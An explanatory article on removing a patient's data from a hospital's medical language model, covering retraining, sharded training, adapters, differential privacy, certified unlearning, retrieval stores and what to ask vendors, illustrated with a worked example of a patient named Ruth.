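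The retraining run has to start from a model that never trained on Ruth's record. If Northfield trains each year's model from the previous year's, and her record entered in 2024, it must go back to the 2023 model and repeat all the later training without her record. So it needs to keep old models and know which data went into each one. Porter and colleagues recommend full retraining as the default for small models, and for high-risk models when deletion requests are few enough.

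Sharded training reduces the work for each deletion request. In the standard version, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated), the developer divides the patients into groups, called shards, and trains a separate model on each. If Northfield has 100,000 training examples, it could make ten shards of about 10,000, with all of a patient's examples in the same shard. To answer a question, the system averages the ten models' probabilities for each token.

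If Ruth's record is in shard 4, only the fourth model has trained on it. Northfield can retrain that model in one hour instead of retraining all ten in ten hours. Slicing can save more time. If training goes through each shard once, in five equal slices, and saves the model after each, a record in the fourth slice affects only the last two saved models. Northfield can then resume from the model saved after the third slice and finish in 24 minutes.

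Even before Ruth asks for deletion, averaging also makes the system less likely to reveal her name. If the fourth model gives "Alder" a probability of 0.9 and the other nine give it 0.0001, the average is 0.09. Someone with the weights could still query the fourth model alone.

The savings shrink when requests arrive together. If *S* is the number of shards and *k* patients fall into them at random, then

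$$\text{average number of shards to retrain} = S\left(1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{S}\right)^{k}\right)$$

With ten shards, one request requires retraining one shard, five requests require retraining 4.1 on average, and twenty require retraining 8.8. A hospital that handled twenty requests in one batch would therefore repeat about 88% of the training. With 100 shards, it would repeat about 18%, but each model would learn from only 1,000 examples. If 20 patients in the collection had a rare tumour, about 82 of the 100 models would never have trained on a case, and their probabilities would dominate the average.

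Zhou and colleagues split a set of handwritten digits into ten shards and trained a model on each. The combined models were 95.7% accurate, compared with 96.2% for one model trained on everything, and the method required storing ten models. Digits are easy to learn from few examples, so the loss of accuracy could be much larger for radiology reports.

The audit did not detect the deletion of 100 records from the shards (p = 0.32, above the usual threshold of 0.05), although the retrained models had never used those records. The guarantee of deletion comes from how the hospital trained the models, so it holds even when a test can't confirm it.

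Zhou and colleagues also tried retraining only the last layers of a single model and concluded that this does not make the model forget enough. The earlier layers were still trained on the deleted records.

### Separate adapters

Ten full copies of a model with billions of weights would be expensive to run. LoRA allows a smaller version of the same idea, with one fixed base model and a separate adapter, or pair of added matrices, for each source of data:

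$$W = W_0 + B_1A_1 + B_2A_2 + \dots + B_nA_n$$

Each source could be a hospital site or a licensed collection of images. If a licence expires, Northfield can drop that collection's adapter within minutes. To delete Ruth's record, Northfield would drop her site's adapter and train a new one on the site's remaining records, leaving the other sites' adapters unchanged.

This is exact deletion only if Northfield trained every adapter independently on the base model. If it trained the second adapter with the first already in place, the second has adjusted to what the first learned from Ruth's data. Any small network that chooses between adapters also needs retraining if it was trained on her data.

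However, adapters trained separately may not work well together. Suppose the base model reports too few effusions, and each of two sites trains an adapter that fully corrects this. Adding both adapters may correct it twice, and the model could then report effusions that aren't there. Using one adapter at a time avoids this, but the model can't use the training from the other sites.

### Differential privacy

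Differential privacy limits what a model can learn from any one patient in the first place. Let *D* and *D*′ be two training sets that differ only in one patient's data. Training is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *B* of possible models,

$$P(\text{train}(D) \in B) \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(\text{train}(D') \in B) + \delta$$

Here ε limits how much one patient's record can change the probability of any result, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. If δ is zero and ε is 0.5, no result can be more than 1.65 times as likely with Ruth's record as without it.

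The usual training method calculates each patient's gradient separately and shortens any that exceed a fixed length. With a maximum length of 1, a gradient of (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). The method then sums the gradients and adds enough random noise to hide whether any one patient was included.

The guarantee also depends on what counts as one patient's data. Software often protects individual training examples, so a patient with *k* examples can have an ε *k* times as large. With MedForget's 320 questions per patient, an ε of 0.1 per question could become 32 per patient, which guarantees practically nothing. The same multiplication applies to groups, so if ten patients each have an ε of 0.5 and all ask for deletion, their combined ε can reach 5.

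This protection lowers accuracy, especially for rare conditions. The model has to turn out almost the same with or without any one patient, so it cannot learn much from the only patient with a rare tumour. The noise has less effect on a common finding such as an effusion, because thousands of patients' records shift the weights in the same direction.

The definition of differential privacy is almost the same as the formal definition of unlearning, so a model trained with a small enough ε already meets the unlearning standard for Ruth without any change. The EDPB also lists differential privacy among the techniques regulators should look for when assessing whether a model is anonymous. But a hospital that did nothing in response to Ruth's request would be relying on another untested legal argument.

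### Certified unlearning

Certified unlearning gives a similar mathematical limit but changes the model after a request. For a very simple model, the change is easy to calculate. Suppose a model has one weight, *w*, which it predicts for everyone, and its loss for each patient is half the squared error. Nine patients have an average value of 4 and Ruth has 14, so training sets *w* to the overall average, 5. The update that removes her is

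$$w' = w + \frac{g}{H}$$

*g* is the gradient of Ruth's loss, 5 − 14 = −9. *H* is the curvature of the loss on the remaining patients, which is 1 for each patient and 9 in total. The new weight is 5 − 1 = 4, exactly what retraining would give. For somewhat more complicated models, the update comes close to the retrained weights. Researchers can prove a limit on the remaining difference and use random noise to hide it.

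This does not extend easily to a language model. With 4 billion weights, *H* is a table with 4 billion rows and as many columns. The loss also has many low points instead of one, so there is no simple proof of how close the updated weights are to the retrained ones. Porter and colleagues consider certified methods for such deep networks largely experimental, and too immature for regulators to require soon.

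### Keeping records outside the weights

A hospital can also avoid training on records it may have to delete. In a retrieval system, the records stay in a searchable store. When a doctor asks about a patient, the software finds the relevant documents and adds them to the model's input. The model uses them to generate its answer, but its weights do not change.

If Ruth asks for deletion, Northfield deletes her documents from the store and their entries from the search index. It can then search for her patient number to confirm that nothing comes up. Northfield can also limit each user of the store to the records of patients they are treating, whereas a model trained on Ruth's record might reveal her name to anyone who can use it.

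Porter and colleagues point out that copies of patient information may remain in saved questions, retrieval logs and any data used for fine-tuning. If Northfield later trained its model on those logs, Ruth's details could enter the weights after all.

Retrieval is a good way to supply facts, such as what Ruth's last report said, but it doesn't make the model better at recognising an effusion. Northfield still has to train on images for that. It could train on records with the names removed and keep the identifiable ones in the retrieval store. This would greatly reduce the amount of data that might need unlearning, though de-identification is imperfect.

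### Approximate unlearning as risk reduction

Porter and colleagues see approximate methods as tools for reducing risk. They warn that these methods may be inadequate when a patient has withdrawn consent, in which case the hospital may need to use certified unlearning, fully retrain the model or retire it. They cite a study of prostate scans from several hospitals in which the model kept much of its performance on the withdrawn data after simple fine-tuning but performed substantially worse on that data after full retraining.

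The main argument for approximate unlearning is speed. Porter and colleagues estimate that approximate methods take hours, while retraining a large model takes days or weeks. If a model is revealing patients' names, a quick but imperfect fix can protect those patients from most users while the hospital prepares a proper one. Approximate unlearning may also be enough when the problem is the model's behaviour, for example when faulty labels have caused it to miss a disease. The hospital can then test whether the harmful behaviour has stopped, and any trace of the data left in the weights matters less.

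Unlearning saves less time for a fine-tuned model. *Forget-MI* saved only hours compared with retraining, before counting the privacy and clinical tests that a hospital would need afterwards. If Northfield can repeat its fine-tuning in ten hours, approximate unlearning makes sense mainly as a temporary measure. The case for approximate unlearning is stronger when the data is in a base model that the hospital can't retrain, but the hospital should then describe the result as lower risk, not as deletion.

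Porter and colleagues suggest approximate unlearning methods for tools that write or summarise clinical notes, although they say they matched methods to uses by expert judgement. When patients withdraw consent, this suggestion fits poorly with the paper's own warning that such tools write free text and that models trained on clinical notes can copy long passages from them.

### What to ask a vendor

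Many hospitals will use a model that runs on a vendor's computers, where they cannot inspect its weights or retrain it. The ICO says their duties still apply. A hospital must choose a service that lets people exercise their rights, and a vendor that only processes data on the hospital's behalf must agree by contract to help with requests. For closed models, the ICO thinks the vendor and hospital are more likely to share legal responsibility, in which case they must agree who handles which duties. A vendor that uses patient data to improve its own model is responsible for that use.

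The safest contract would forbid the vendor to train on the hospital's data and set a date for deleting saved questions and answers. If the vendor does fine-tune a model for the hospital, Porter and colleagues recommend asking for:

- a record of which data went into each version of the model
- the deletion method it will use, and how strong a guarantee that method gives
- deadlines, and limits on how much accuracy the model may lose
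- test results after each deletion, including results for different groups of patients
- a log of changes that nobody can alter later

The hospital should also ask for the same privacy tests on a retrained model, even if only from a trial deletion. It needs to know what happens to backups and older versions.

The hospital can collect some evidence itself to check a vendor's written assurance of deletion. It could add 200 invented patients to the data it sends for fine-tuning and hold back 200 similar ones. Before any deletion, the model should answer questions about the first group better than questions about the second, or the test can't detect anything. The hospital then requests deletion of the first group and repeats the questions. If the model still does better on those patients, the deletion has failed. If it does equally well on both groups, the vendor may have deleted the data or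 only suppressed the answers, so the hospital would also want an independent auditor to inspect the training records.

When an organisation uses someone else's base model, the EDPB expects it to check separately where that model's training data came from and whether a regulator or court has found that the developer broke the law. British hospitals may get more help, as the ICO plans to publish a resource to help public bodies check cloud-based AI tools before they buy them, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO updates AI plans for 2026/27*.

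The contract should also let the hospital restrict or suspend the system, or return to a version that never used the record, if the vendor can't carry out a deletion. Without these rights, Northfield might have to choose between refusing Ruth's request and breaking its contract.
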